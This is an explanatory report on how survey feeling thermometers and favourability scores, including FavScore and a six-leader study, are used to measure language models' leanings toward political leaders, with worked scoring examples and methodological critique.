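# Feeling-thermometer and favourability scores as measures of language models' opinions about public figures

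## What a feeling thermometer measures in people, and what changes when a model answers

A feeling thermometer is a survey question that asks people to rate a person or group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), usually with 50 as neutral. Political scientists have used it since the 1960s to measure how Americans feel about their politicians. More recently, researchers have put thermometers and similar questions to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and taken the answers as evidence of whom a model favours. A favourability score is any number obtained this way, on any scale, from one question or many. FavScore, for instance, averages a model's answers to 39 survey questions about one leader.

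### The question and its neighbours

The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, made the thermometer a standard tool. According to Weisberg and Miller's *Evaluation of the Feeling Thermometer*, a report on a 1979 pilot survey, ANES respondents have rated possible presidential candidates this way since 1968. The current wording appears in the 2024 election questionnaire (ANES, 2025). Ratings from 50 to 100 mean that respondents "feel favorable and warm toward the person". Ratings from 0 to 50 mean that they do not feel favourable and "don't care too much for that person". Respondents choose 50 if they feel neither particularly warm nor particularly cold, and can skip names they do not recognise. The wording is a little lopsided, since the upper half describes warmth and the lower half describes something milder than hostility.

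ANES measures presidential approval separately, by asking whether respondents approve or disapprove of the way the president is handling the job, and then whether they do so strongly or not strongly. There are four possible answers and no midpoint. The question is about conduct in office, and a voter can like a president and still think he is doing the job badly. Favourable/unfavourable questions, common in commercial polls, are closer to the thermometer because they ask for an overall opinion of the person, but they record the direction of that opinion and little about its strength. ANES (2007) set out an alternative in which respondents say whether they like a politician, dislike him or neither, and then whether they do so a great deal, a moderate amount or a little. This gives seven possible answers, each labelled in words.

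### How people use the scale

Respondents use few of the thermometer's 101 points. In the 1970s ANES interviewers handed them a card with verbal labels at nine points (0, 15, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 85 and 100), and in the 1978 study 96% of the ratings of five leading politicians fell on one of the nine. Weisberg and Miller tried a new card with labels only at 0, 50 and 100. With it, the share of ratings on the nine old points dropped to 60%, and the share at 75, which the old card had not labelled, rose from under 1% to 11%. But 96% of ratings were multiples of five, and the share at 50 rose from 17% to 24%.

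The new card also made politicians look less popular. Roughly a hundred respondents used both cards about three weeks apart, and 58% of their ratings were above 50 with the old card, compared with 43% with the new one. News during those three weeks could explain some of the drop, but it appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, so the labels are the more likely cause.

A rating of 50 can reflect different states of mind. The old card labelled it "no feeling at all" and the new one "neither warm nor cold". Someone who has weighed up a senator and ended up neutral may choose 50, and so may someone who barely knows the name. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, suggest that people without an attitude may pick a midpoint because it is a safe answer. ANES tries to keep these cases apart. When a respondent says "don't know" in a face-to-face interview,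 the interviewer probes, then uses separate codes for not knowing where to rate the person and not recognising the name. Online, respondents who do not recognise a name click on to the next one.

Politicians rated at 50 also had less support than average, so 50 does not work as the middle of the scale. Weisberg and Miller asked respondents which of the five politicians they would be willing to vote for, and the average respondent named 1.86 of them, or 37%. Respondents were willing to vote for 16% of the politicians they rated at exactly 50 with the old card, and 25% with the new one.

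People also differ in how they turn a feeling into a number. Wilcox, Sigelman and Cook (1989), in *Some Like It Hot*, found that some respondents give higher readings to every group they rate and that some use more of the scale. The higher readings are a level shift, which raises every score but leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Using more of the scale is harder to deal with because it enlarges those differences. Pasek and Krosnick (2009), in *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design in Political Science*, conclude that one person's 80 may equal another's 65. *Towards Meaningful Inferences From Attitudinal Thermometer Rating* (2019) models this formally, assuming that respondents have definite preferences but construct their numbers in different ways.

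Pasek and Krosnick conclude that 101 points are far too many and recommend seven, each with a verbal label, for questions that run from dislike to like. Alwin (1997) found nearly the opposite in *Feeling thermometers versus 7-point scales*, where questions with more answer categories were both more reliable and more valid. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people who answer in multiples of five use at most 21 points. The long scale may do little harm as long as nobody treats the difference between 62 and 64 as meaningful.

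### Why a human score still counts as evidence of an attitude

In this report, an attitude is a lasting tendency to evaluate something positively or negatively that shows in more than one kind of behaviour. A thermometer score is a single answer, so it should count as evidence of an attitude only if the person gives similar scores at other times and behaves in ways consistent with them.

There is decent evidence that people's ratings are stable over time. Among respondents who used both of Weisberg and Miller's cards, in interviews three weeks apart, the two sets of ratings correlated at between .61 (for Gerald Ford) and .73 (for Jimmy Carter). Those figures probably understate how steady the feelings were, because the card changed between interviews, but three weeks is a short interval. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective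 Polarization*, tested whether earlier questions affect the ratings. They had 1,000 Americans rate the two parties after answering either some 40 political questions or a set of questions about phones, food and leisure. The political questions did not widen the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. The estimated effect was −2.7 points with a standard error of 3.0, which leaves room for a small effect but not a large one.

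The scores also correlate with people's choices. Weisberg and Miller found that respondents said they would vote for 84% to 87% of the politicians they rated at 80 or above, and for 4% to 9% of those they rated below 50. When 62 respondents both rated and ranked all five politicians, the two orders agreed on 90% of the pairs that had different ratings. Both findings compare one survey answer with another, whereas turnout is closer to a measure of behaviour. Old North State Politics (2018), a politics blog, reports the political scientist Campbell's figures from the 2004 ANES, which put turnout at 62% among respondents cool towards their own party's candidate and 86% among the warmest. Surveys tend to overstate turnout, so both figures may be too high, but a 24-point gap is hard to explain if the ratings are noise.

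Survey researchers divide the question of quality into two. Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or asks it in an equivalent way. Validity is how far it captures the thing it claims to measure. Alwin and Krosnick define reliability through a simple model in which each observed score y is a true score τ plus a random error ε:

y = τ + ε, and reliability = variance of τ ÷ variance of y

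If ratings of a senator have a variance of 600 across the public, and 200 of that comes from random error, their reliability is 400 ÷ 600, or about .67. The square root of the reliability, about .82, is the highest correlation the ratings could show with anything else, including votes. Low reliability therefore limits validity, but a reliable question can still be invalid if it consistently measures the wrong thing.

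### What a language model is

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer one token at a time. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies that give psychological tests to models, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, developers adjust the function's billions of parameters until it predicts the next token well across a large collection of books, articles and websites. In post-training, they adjust it further, using human-written examples and human judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. Nearly all the models the public uses have gone through both phases.

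A model's training text can determine its ratings. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) took two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no training as an assistant, and trained one further on 4.7 million tweets by Republican users and the other on as many by Democrats. They had each copy complete the phrase "X is the" (or "X are the") 1,000 times for each of the 30 people and groups on a 2020 ANES thermometer list, rather than asking it for a number. A second program marked each completion as negative, neutral or positive, and the average of these marks was the score. For 97% of the names, the higher score came from the copy trained on tweets from the party whose voters had given the higher ratings in the survey. The figure fell to 85% when the prompt was only the name. The researchers interpreted the scores as describing the two groups of Twitter users and made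 no claim about what GPT-2 itself favoured.

The text that a model receives is its prompt. With today's assistants, this usually begins with a system prompt, written by the developer or by a company that uses the model in its own product. The system prompt often gives the model a name, a role and rules of conduct, and users do not normally see it. Two researchers who type the same thermometer question may therefore give the model different texts if one uses a consumer app and the other queries the underlying model directly. Ye and colleagues add that an instruction to play a role can change the personality and values that a model displays.

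### Why a thousand answers are not a thousand respondents

Sampling temperature, which is unrelated to the feeling thermometer, controls how much chance affects the program's choice of each token. At temperature 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely one.

Sampling temperature can change a model's average rating even when the model and the question stay the same. For example, a hypothetical model asked to rate a governor might answer 50 with probability .6, 60 with probability .3 and 70 with probability .1. At temperature 1, the average of many answers will be 55. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about .78, .20 and .02, and the average falls to roughly 52. If the most likely answer is always chosen, the rating is 50 every time.

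If a researcher collects 1,000 answers at temperature 1, the standard error of the average is about 0.2 points, which would be very precise for a poll. But the model's answers are repeated draws from one set of probabilities, whereas a poll's answers come from different people, and their spread shows how the electorate divides. The 1,000 answers give a precise estimate of the average for one model under one prompt, but they don't show how the model would answer a reworded question.

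The usual evidence for an attitude is also weaker when a model answers. Alwin and Krosnick treat reliability as a property of a population of people, because it compares real differences between respondents with random error. A single model provides no differences between respondents. A researcher can compare the model's ratings of different politicians, or compare several models, but has to say which. Stability over time is some evidence of an attitude in a person, but it is almost guaranteed in a model, because the parameters of a given version stay fixed until its developer changes them. Consistency across equivalent wordings, a reversed scale or a different order of names is a harder test. The model's training text may also have included published poll results about the same politician, so a plausible score may partly reflect other people's ratings.

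Comparing scores between groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way in both groups or languages. It can fail in people for reasons as mundane as how the survey is given. In 2012 and 2016, ANES interviewed some respondents in person and others online, and Tyler and Iyengar found that the gap between own-party and other-party ratings was 8 to 9 points larger online. They could not tell which figure was nearer the truth. The same problem arises when a model answers in English and then in Arabic. Comparing a model with human respondents raises a deeper problem. Ye and colleagues ask whether a word such as "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. When they apply such words to models, they use them as names for patterns in the output and make no claim about an inner state.

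The word stance has that modest sense here: a consistent lean for or against someone in a model's output, with no claim that the model feels anything. Whether a favourability score shows even that much is in dispute. Researchers have read the number in four ways, and many of them hold more than one:

- The score records a stance of the model, a lean that should also appear when the model writes, advises or chooses.
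- The score repeats what the training text says about the person, so that it describes the writers of that text.
- The score is a product of the questionnaire, which draws a number out of the model through its wording, its scale or its lack of any way to refuse.
- The score belongs to the role that the model is playing, whether the default assistant or a character set up in the prompt, and a different role would give a different score.

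## How a favourability score is built for a language model

A language model produces text, so researchers have to make several decisions to get a score for a politician, and each decision can change the score. They choose whom to ask about, how to word the question, which answers to allow, how many times to ask and what to do when the model gives no usable answer.

Two studies made nearly opposite design choices. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six leaders thousands of times on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) introduced FavScore, which uses 39 questions answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They asked eight models every question about each of 197 leaders, once per language. Neither covers a model released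 in 2026.

### From a name to a number

A short list of famous names lets researchers compare individuals, but six leaders are too few to support a claim about autocrats or democrats in general. A list of nearly every leader in the world allows researchers to compare the two groups, but it includes people who are barely mentioned in the training text. Some may have taken office after that text ends. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked a November 2024 version of GPT-4o how Mark Carney was handling Canada's economy, although he did not become prime minister until March 2025. The model can still answer such a question, but its answer is based on Carney's earlier career, on Canada, or on nothing in particular.

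Some rating questions measure liking more directly than others. Someone who detests Vladimir Putin could still give him a high mark for increasing Russia's global influence. Researchers can also analyse ordinary prose instead of asking for ratings. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* used a program to classify the tone of models' open-ended text about US legislators, Supreme Court justices, journalists and Western leaders as positive, neutral or negative. This removes the survey scale, but the score depends on how well the program classifies tone.

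If the researcher uses a scale with a neutral answer, a model can give that answer for every figure, and the researcher learns little. Forced choice, a format with no neutral answer and no way to decline, picks up weak leans that a neutral answer would hide, but it could also produce a lean where there was none.

Researchers then decide whether to ask for a reason, and whether it should come before or after the rating. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so an explanation can change the rating only if it comes first. Explanations help researchers check answers, for instance by showing that the text leading up to an "approve" avoids taking any position. But a paragraph that weighs achievements against criticisms may pull the rating towards the middle, so scores with and without reasons are not strictly comparable.

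How many times researchers need to ask each question depends partly on the sampling temperature. Above 0, they need many answers. At 0, one should be enough, but commercial services do not always return the same reply, because tiny numerical differences between runs can change which token ranks highest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found such variation when they ran the F-scale, a questionnaire of 30 statements about authoritarian attitudes, three times at temperature 0. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.08 and 0.40 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model and language. They could afford only one run of FavScore, so it is unknown how much its scores would vary.

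Researchers usually ask the model to reply in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each answer in a labelled field that a program can read. The program cannot use a reply that breaks the format, even if a person could find the rating in it. Some replies contain no rating. Chang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasons in a variant of their survey, and the passage they print on Xi Jinping lists his reported strengths and the criticisms of him but gives no score.

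A researcher can drop missing answers, count them as neutral or report them separately. Dropping them is harmless only if the model would have answered those questions much like the others. The last step is usually to average the answers, which treats them as evenly spaced, so moving from "disapprove" to "approve" counts as much as moving from "approve" to "strongly approve".

### Weighting the numbers by their probability

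Asking the same question thousands of times is a slow way to measure something the model has already computed. A researcher who can see the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", at the point where the rating should appear, can use them as weights:

expected rating = Σ k·p(k) ÷ Σ p(k), for k = 1 to 5

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of .05, .15, .50, .18 and .02 to the ratings 1 to 5 for one leader. These add up to .90, and the remaining .10 belongs to tokens that do not begin a rating, such as the first word of a refusal. The weighted sum is 2.67, and dividing it by .90 gives an expected rating of 2.97. Suppose that for a second leader the probability of a 3 is .40 and that of a 4 is .28, with the rest unchanged. The expected rating rises to 3.08, but at temperature 0 the model would output 3 for both leaders.

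One request can therefore replace a large sample, and the missing .10 roughly measures the model's tendency to refuse. However, many commercial services withhold the probabilities or return only the largest few. A thermometer rating such as 75 may also be more than one token, which complicates the sum. If the model writes its reasons first, the probabilities depend on those reasons. After a paragraph justifying a 4, nearly all the probability may fall on "4", so the researcher again has to average many replies. Neither of the two studies used this method. Chang and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues over different questions.

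### Chang and colleagues: six leaders in one long questionnaire

Chang and colleagues adapted their questions from human rights reports and from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They sent each model a single prompt that described it as "a political respondent analyzing international politics" and listed 72 questions. The model had to return 72 numbers and no explanation.

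Thirty of the study's 72 questions concern ten countries and organisations, such as Taiwan and NATO. The other 42 consist of seven questions about each of six leaders: Xi Jinping, Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Emmanuel Macron. The first covers overall opinion, on a scale from very unfavourable (1) through neutral (3) to very favourable (5). The rest cover domestic policy, international relations, the economy, global influence, human rights and the environment. The study's main comparison of leaders covers only domestic policy, international relations, human rights and the environment. Each score is the average of many answers to a single question.

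All the questions use the same labels, and each number has three meanings. A 5 stands for "Very favorable / Strongly support / Highly successful", which puts an opinion of a person and a judgement of his success on the same scale. The model also answers all the questions in one reply, writing its ratings in sequence, so each rating can depend on the ones before it. A low rating for Putin, for example, could make the next leader look better by contrast. The researchers randomised the order of the questions to limit such effects.

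The researchers collected all the responses between 3 and 5 March 2025, a short period chosen to keep new information from reaching the models. They collected 5,000 responses from GPT-4o, 1,200 from DeepSeek, 3,000 from Grok and 10,000 from Mistral. The sample sizes differ because OpenAI and Mistral accepted requests in batches, while the researchers had to query the other two models one request at a time. They call the OpenAI model GPT4o-mini in one passage and GPT-4o elsewhere, and their statistical tests imply about 31,250 responses, although the stated samples add up to 19,200.

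With samples this large, very small differences become statistically significant. DeepSeek's and Mistral's ratings of the United States differed significantly, but only by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which seems too small to matter.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether DeepSeek's ratings depended on the sampling temperature, running 100 trials at each of five settings. The averages varied by no more than 0.6 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They conclude that a small number of samples is probably enough for this kind of audit. That seems a little optimistic, since 0.6 points is more than twice the difference between GPT-4o and Grok in their overall ratings of Xi (0.26).

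A further check used three invented leaders, Elena Vostrikov, Jamal Okech and Matías del Sol. The researchers mixed these names with the real ones, told the models to answer −99 for any leader they did not recognise, and asked separately whether each person was a world leader. In at least 500 trials, GPT-4o handled the invented names correctly 99.8% of the time and DeepSeek 100%. Both models can therefore distinguish famous politicians from invented ones when the prompt lets them mark a name as unrecognised. The main questionnaire had no such option, so the check does not show what score an unfamiliar name would have received there. This hardly matters for leaders as famous as these six, but it would matter a good deal for a list of 197.

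### FavScore: 39 questions about 197 leaders

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues started with the countries that the United States recognises as independent and used Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook to identify their leaders. Where a country had both a president and a prime minister, they chose the one with more executive power. The list dates from April 2025, so it includes Olaf Scholz, who left office as German chancellor two days before the first run.

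They then sorted the leaders using a dataset from the V-Dem Institute, a research group that rates how democratic countries are. They combined V-Dem's closed and electoral autocracies into an authoritarian group, and its electoral and liberal democracies into a democratic one. Twenty-two countries, most of them very small, have no V-Dem label, so their leaders are in neither group.

The researchers chose 39 questions after reviewing more than 300 from Pew, ANES and the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey.

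| Category | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 4 | Handling of the job, leading the government, trust, effect on the country |
| Policy approval | 10 | Economy, education, environment, foreign policy, healthcare, immigration, infrastructure, jobs, national security, social security |
| Traits | 17 | For example honest, likeable, knowledgeable, a good communicator, able to get things done |
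| Feelings | 4 | Anger, fear, hope, pride |
| Outlook | 4 | Whether the country is going in the right direction, and whether its general, economic and employment situations will improve within a year |

Every question has the same weight, so the traits make up 44% of the score and overall approval about 10%. Several of the traits concern ability, so a model could rate a dictator highly on strong leadership and willingness to make hard decisions even if its other answers about him are very unfavourable. The outlook questions are partly forecasts, so a well-liked leader of a country in recession may score badly on them.

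The researchers left out questions that clearly favoured one type of regime, such as those on civil rights, to see whether a gap would appear without them. They also replaced questions of fact with questions of opinion, asking whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy rather than whether the leader is boosting it. Chang and colleagues did the opposite on both points, asking about each leader's human rights record and success in boosting the economy. An autocrat should therefore lose points in their survey that he would keep in FavScore, even if the same model answered both.

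The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta from the United States, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B from China, and Ministral-8B from France. The researchers sent each question as a separate request, so one leader's rating could not influence the next. They instructed the model to explain its reasoning before choosing one of four answers (strongly disapprove, disapprove, approve, strongly approve). Asking 39 questions about each of 197 leaders took 7,683 requests per model in each of two languages, English and Mandarin, or more than 120,000 in total. The researchers ran the requests between 8 and 17 May 2025 at temperature 0. The conference version (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions and formula and appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference.

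The researchers considered testing reworded approval questions but did not have the budget. They tested a neutral answer only on the F-scale, where adding one made no statistically significant difference in any of three models. The F-scale's statements name no politicians, so a neutral answer might matter more in FavScore.

### From 39 answers to one score

The researchers number the answers from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 4 (strongly approve) and convert each number x to a value s between −1 and +1:

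s = (x − 2.5) ÷ 1.5

A leader's FavScore is the average of these values. Suppose a model gives a prime minister 3 answers of "strongly approve", 20 of "approve", 15 of "disapprove" and 1 of "strongly disapprove".

| Answer | x | s | Number of answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly approve | 4 | +1 | 3 | +3.00 |
| Approve | 3 | +0.33 | 20 | +6.67 |
| Disapprove | 2 | −0.33 | 15 | −5.00 |
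| Strongly disapprove | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

The contributions add up to 3.67, and dividing by 39 gives a FavScore of about +0.09. The researchers plot 95% confidence intervals around individual leaders' scores, calculated from the spread of the answers. Here the interval would run from about −0.05 to +0.23, so the sign of the score is uncertain. The interval reflects differences between the 39 questions, but not variation between runs or wordings.

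When an answer is missing, the researchers average the rest. If 8 of the prime minister's 15 "disapprove" answers were missing, the score would rise from +0.09 to +0.20. The researchers checked whether missing answers were more common for democratic or authoritarian leaders and found little imbalance in the models that skipped the most questions. This makes it less likely that missing answers skewed the comparison between the two groups, but both groups' scores could still be too high if a model mainly skips questions it would have answered harshly.

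A "yes" to the questions about anger or fear is unfavourable to the leader, so these answers should count in reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not state in the paper whether they reversed them. The answer labels are also ambiguous here. If a model answers "approve" when asked whether a leader's actions evoke fear, the answer could mean "yes" or could express approval of the leader.

If the scores are not reversed and a model answers "approve", meaning "yes", to both questions about an autocrat, his score will be about 0.03 too high. If it answers "disapprove" to both questions about a democrat, her score will be about 0.03 too low. The gap between them will then be about 0.07 too small, a modest but not trivial error that would hide part of a preference for democratic leaders.

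### How far the scores lie from the midpoint

Published FavScores are easier to judge when converted back to the original four-point scale with x = 2.5 + 1.5s, where s is the FavScore. The midpoint, 2.5, is halfway between "disapprove" and "approve". In English, the lowest average for authoritarian leaders was −0.21 (2.19 on the original scale), from Ministral-8B, and the highest average for democratic leaders was +0.21 (2.81), from Llama 4 Maverick. The other English averages lie between these two, so all of them are less than a third of a point from the midpoint. The Mandarin averages are within half a point of it.

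The formula is part of the reason these scores look lukewarm. A leader who receives a plain "approve" on all 39 questions scores only +0.33, and a higher score requires some answers of "strongly approve". Llama's English averages were +0.21 for democratic leaders and +0.06 for authoritarian ones. If it had used only the two middle answers, it would have approved on about 81% of the questions for the first group and 59% for the second. The gap of 0.15, which may look small on a scale from −1 to +1, would then amount to almost 9 of the 39 questions.

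Very different sets of answers can average to about zero. A model that mildly approves on half the questions and mildly disapproves on the other half gets about the same score as one that strongly approves on half and strongly disapproves on the rest.

### The Wasserstein distance

Two groups of leaders can have similar average scores but different distributions, for instance because one group contains both the most and the least popular leaders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore also report the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change to one group's scores that would make their distribution match the other group's.

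For two groups of equal size, the calculation is simple. Sort each group from lowest to highest, pair the scores in that order and average the gaps, ignoring their signs. Suppose three authoritarian leaders score −0.3, 0.0 and +0.3, and three democratic leaders score −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.17. The difference in means is only 0.10, because in the last pair the authoritarian leader has the higher score and cancels part of the others' gap. When the groups differ in size, the same method compares them percentile by percentile:

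W = ∫₀¹ |Q_D(u) − Q_A(u)| du

Here Q_D(u) is the score below which a share u of the democratic leaders fall, and Q_A(u) is the same for the authoritarian leaders.

The Wasserstein distance can never be smaller than the difference in means, and the two are equal when one group scores at least as high as the other at every percentile. For Llama 4 Maverick in English, the mean was 0.2082 for democrats and 0.0592 for autocrats, and both the difference and the Wasserstein distance were 0.1490. Llama's lowest-rated democrats therefore scored at least as high as its lowest-rated autocrats, and the same held in the middle and at the top.

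Across all eight models and both languages, the Wasserstein distance exceeds the difference in means by less than 0.014, so it adds little in this study. The distance is also always positive, so readers have to look at the means to see which group scored higher.

### Comparing leaders and comparing models

Chang and colleagues distinguish absolute bias from relative bias. Absolute bias compares one model's ratings of different leaders, while relative bias compares different models' ratings of the same leader. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other three models did, which suggests a relative bias in his favour, but it rated Macron higher than Xi.

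Despite its name, absolute bias is not measured against an outside standard of what a leader deserves. If a model rates Zelenskyy above Putin, the model may be biased, or the scores may reflect differences between the two men that most observers would accept. Comparing different models' scores for the same leader helps, because if one model's score for Xi is unusually high or low, Xi's record alone cannot explain it.

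Comparisons between models can be distorted by a level shift, because some models, like some survey respondents, rate everyone higher. DeepSeek's overall rating of Xi was 1.06 points above Mistral's, but DeepSeek also rated the other five leaders 0.41 points higher on average. Subtracting that average leaves a difference of about 0.65 points specific to Xi, a reduction of more than a third. The same calculation reduces the difference between DeepSeek and GPT-4o from 1.38 points to 1.14. DeepSeek therefore still shows more relative favour towards Xi than either model after the adjustment. Chang and colleagues test the differences one leader at a time and do not make this adjustment.

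FavScore's main comparison, between democratic and authoritarian leaders rated by the same model, is a case of absolute bias in this sense. Adding the same amount to all of a model's scores doesn't change the gap between the two groups, but a tendency to give stronger answers does. If one model says "strongly approve" wherever another says "approve", and "strongly disapprove" wherever the other says "disapprove", its gap will be three times as large, even though the two models agree about which leaders deserve approval.

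## The view that the score records a stance of the model

On this view, a model that rates one leader above another consistently favours that leader, and should do so even when nobody asks for a rating. This need not involve any feeling. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, writes that language models do not have feelings, at least not of the human kind, but argues that a model takes a normative stance when it praises some users' plans and not others. In one of his examples, GPT-4o answered "That's great!" when a user was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, but replied that campaigning was a significant decision when the candidate was Donald Trump.

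The researchers who collected the main ratings are more guarded. Chang and colleagues say they do not claim that language models reflect actual human attitudes. They do speak of favouritism, but they think the models probably inherit viewpoints from their data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that Claude's refusals may hide its "actual preferences", a phrase that implies the model has a stance, but they also trace the English scores to the training text. Both groups therefore combine the stance view with at least one of the other views.

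### Democratic and authoritarian leaders in English

All eight models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested gave democratic leaders a higher average FavScore than authoritarian ones when asked in English. The table's last column converts this gap into steps on the four-point answer scale, where one step is the distance from "disapprove" to "approve".

| Model | Authoritarian | Democratic | Gap | Gap in answer steps |
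|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | +0.19 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −0.08 | +0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | +0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | +0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.06 | +0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

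The gaps range from 0.14 to 0.24 on a scale two units long. This is about a fifth to a third of one answer step, equivalent to answering one step more favourably on 8 to 14 of the 39 questions. All the models scored the democratic leaders higher than the authoritarian ones, but Llama and DeepSeek gave even the authoritarian leaders a slightly positive average, while Gemini and Ministral gave even the democratic leaders a slightly negative one. Claude's figures are the least reliable because it gave no usable answer to a third of the English questions.

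If each model were equally likely to favour either group, the chance that all eight would favour the same one would be 1 in 128. But that calculation assumes the models are independent, and they were probably trained on much of the same public text.

The same eight models also rejected authoritarian ideas in the abstract. Their English averages on the F-scale, a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, were between 1.89 and 2.79, well below the midpoint of 3.5. A test that asked for no ratings gave a result in the same direction. When the models were asked in English to name role models of various nationalities, about 62% of the political figures they named were democratic and 36% were authoritarian.

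The agreement is weaker when the models are compared with each other. A model with a strong stance against authoritarianism should have both a low F-scale score and a large gap between the two groups of leaders. Claude and Gemini had the two lowest F-scale scores but two of the smaller gaps, while Grok had the largest gap and the second-highest F-scale score. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between F-scale score and gap is about +0.4, not negative as a single underlying stance would predict. Eight models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, but the results do not support the idea that both tests measure how anti-authoritarian a model is.

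### Six leaders and four models

Chang and colleagues' English ratings are just as orderly. All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy above neutral overall, and Putin and Trump below it. Three also rated Xi below neutral. DeepSeek rated him above it, the only exception among the 24 combinations of model and leader. Regime type does not explain the split, since Trump falls on the same side as Putin and Xi although FavScore's list classes the United States as a liberal democracy. A model's average for democratic leaders can evidently hide large differences among them.

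DeepSeek rated Xi favourably on domestic policy and international relations, somewhat favourably on the environment and slightly below neutral on human rights. Grok gave the harshest ratings overall but rated Zelenskyy very positively. Chang and colleagues point out that this is contrary to the stated views of Elon Musk, who controls the company that makes Grok. Any stance Grok has on Zelenskyy is therefore not simply a copy of Musk's.

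Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek rated both Xi and Putin significantly higher than the other models did. The study's appendix, *Statistical Tests for Figures*, lists the difference between each pair of models. The table shows how many points DeepSeek's overall rating of each leader was above (+) or below (−) those of the other three models on the five-point scale.

| Leader | Compared with GPT-4o | Compared with Mistral | Compared with Grok |
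|---|---|---|---|
| Xi | +1.38 | +1.06 | +1.64 |
| Putin | +0.46 | +0.70 | +1.17 |
| Trump | +0.57 | +0.60 | +0.78 |
| Macron | +0.35 | +0.76 | +0.99 |
| Zelenskyy | +0.11 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Biden | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.21 |

Xi stands out in every column, but Putin does not. DeepSeek's ratings exceeded GPT-4o's by more for Trump than for Putin, and exceeded Mistral's by more for Macron than for Putin. This looks more like general leniency than sympathy for Putin, though leniency had little room to show for Zelenskyy and Biden. The appendix tests three other questions about each leader, with less uniform results. On two of them, GPT-4o rated Putin higher than DeepSeek did, by 0.13 and 0.53 points. On one, the two models' ratings of Xi differed by 0.03 points, which is not statistically significant. The finding about Xi is therefore fairly solid, while the one about Putin depends on the question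 and the comparison model.

### What repeated sampling can rule out

Chang and colleagues' average ratings varied by at most 0.6 points across sampling temperatures. DeepSeek's overall rating of Xi was more than a point above every other model's, so temperature can hardly explain that gap. The 0.46-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4o on Putin is within the variation across temperatures. FavScore was run only once, so its scores cannot be checked this way, but each group's average covers dozens of leaders and 39 questions about each, which should cancel out much of the noise in single answers.

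Stability of this kind shows that the ratings are not due to chance in sampling, but it doesn't favour the stance reading over the other three. A model would also give stable ratings if it merely repeated the tone of its training text, or if it always reacted to a questionnaire or a role in the same way.

### The tone of free text

David Rozado's Manhattan Institute study of ordinary prose is more useful here, because the models he studied did not have to use a rating scale. Rozado asked 20 conversational models for commentary on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Each model wrote 15 short texts about each person, or 4,350 per model, in response to neutral requests such as "What are the most important facts to know about this person?" GPT-4o-mini then scored the tone of each text as −1, 0 or +1, and Rozado averaged the scores separately for left-of-centre and right-of-centre figures.

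The models tended to write more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right. Rozado calls the asymmetry stark and charts it for each model, but he gives no average gap across the models. The models' tone also varied more among figures on the right than among those on the left, so a low average for the right need not mean that they wrote negatively about everyone in that group.

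Rozado's study included two models that researchers had deliberately trained on politically skewed text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and each wrote more warmly about its own side. The measure therefore detects a lean where one is known to exist. His three other tests, of partisan vocabulary, policy recommendations and political questionnaires, also placed the conversational models left of centre on average.

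At least two other things could explain the gap. If more of the right-of-centre figures on the list had been at the centre of scandals or prosecutions, accurate summaries of the facts would be more negative about them on average. The gap could also come from GPT-4o-mini, the language model that assigned the marks. Rozado ranked the larger GPT-4o among the most left-leaning systems he tested, and if GPT-4o-mini shares that lean, it could give the same tone different marks depending on whom the text is about.

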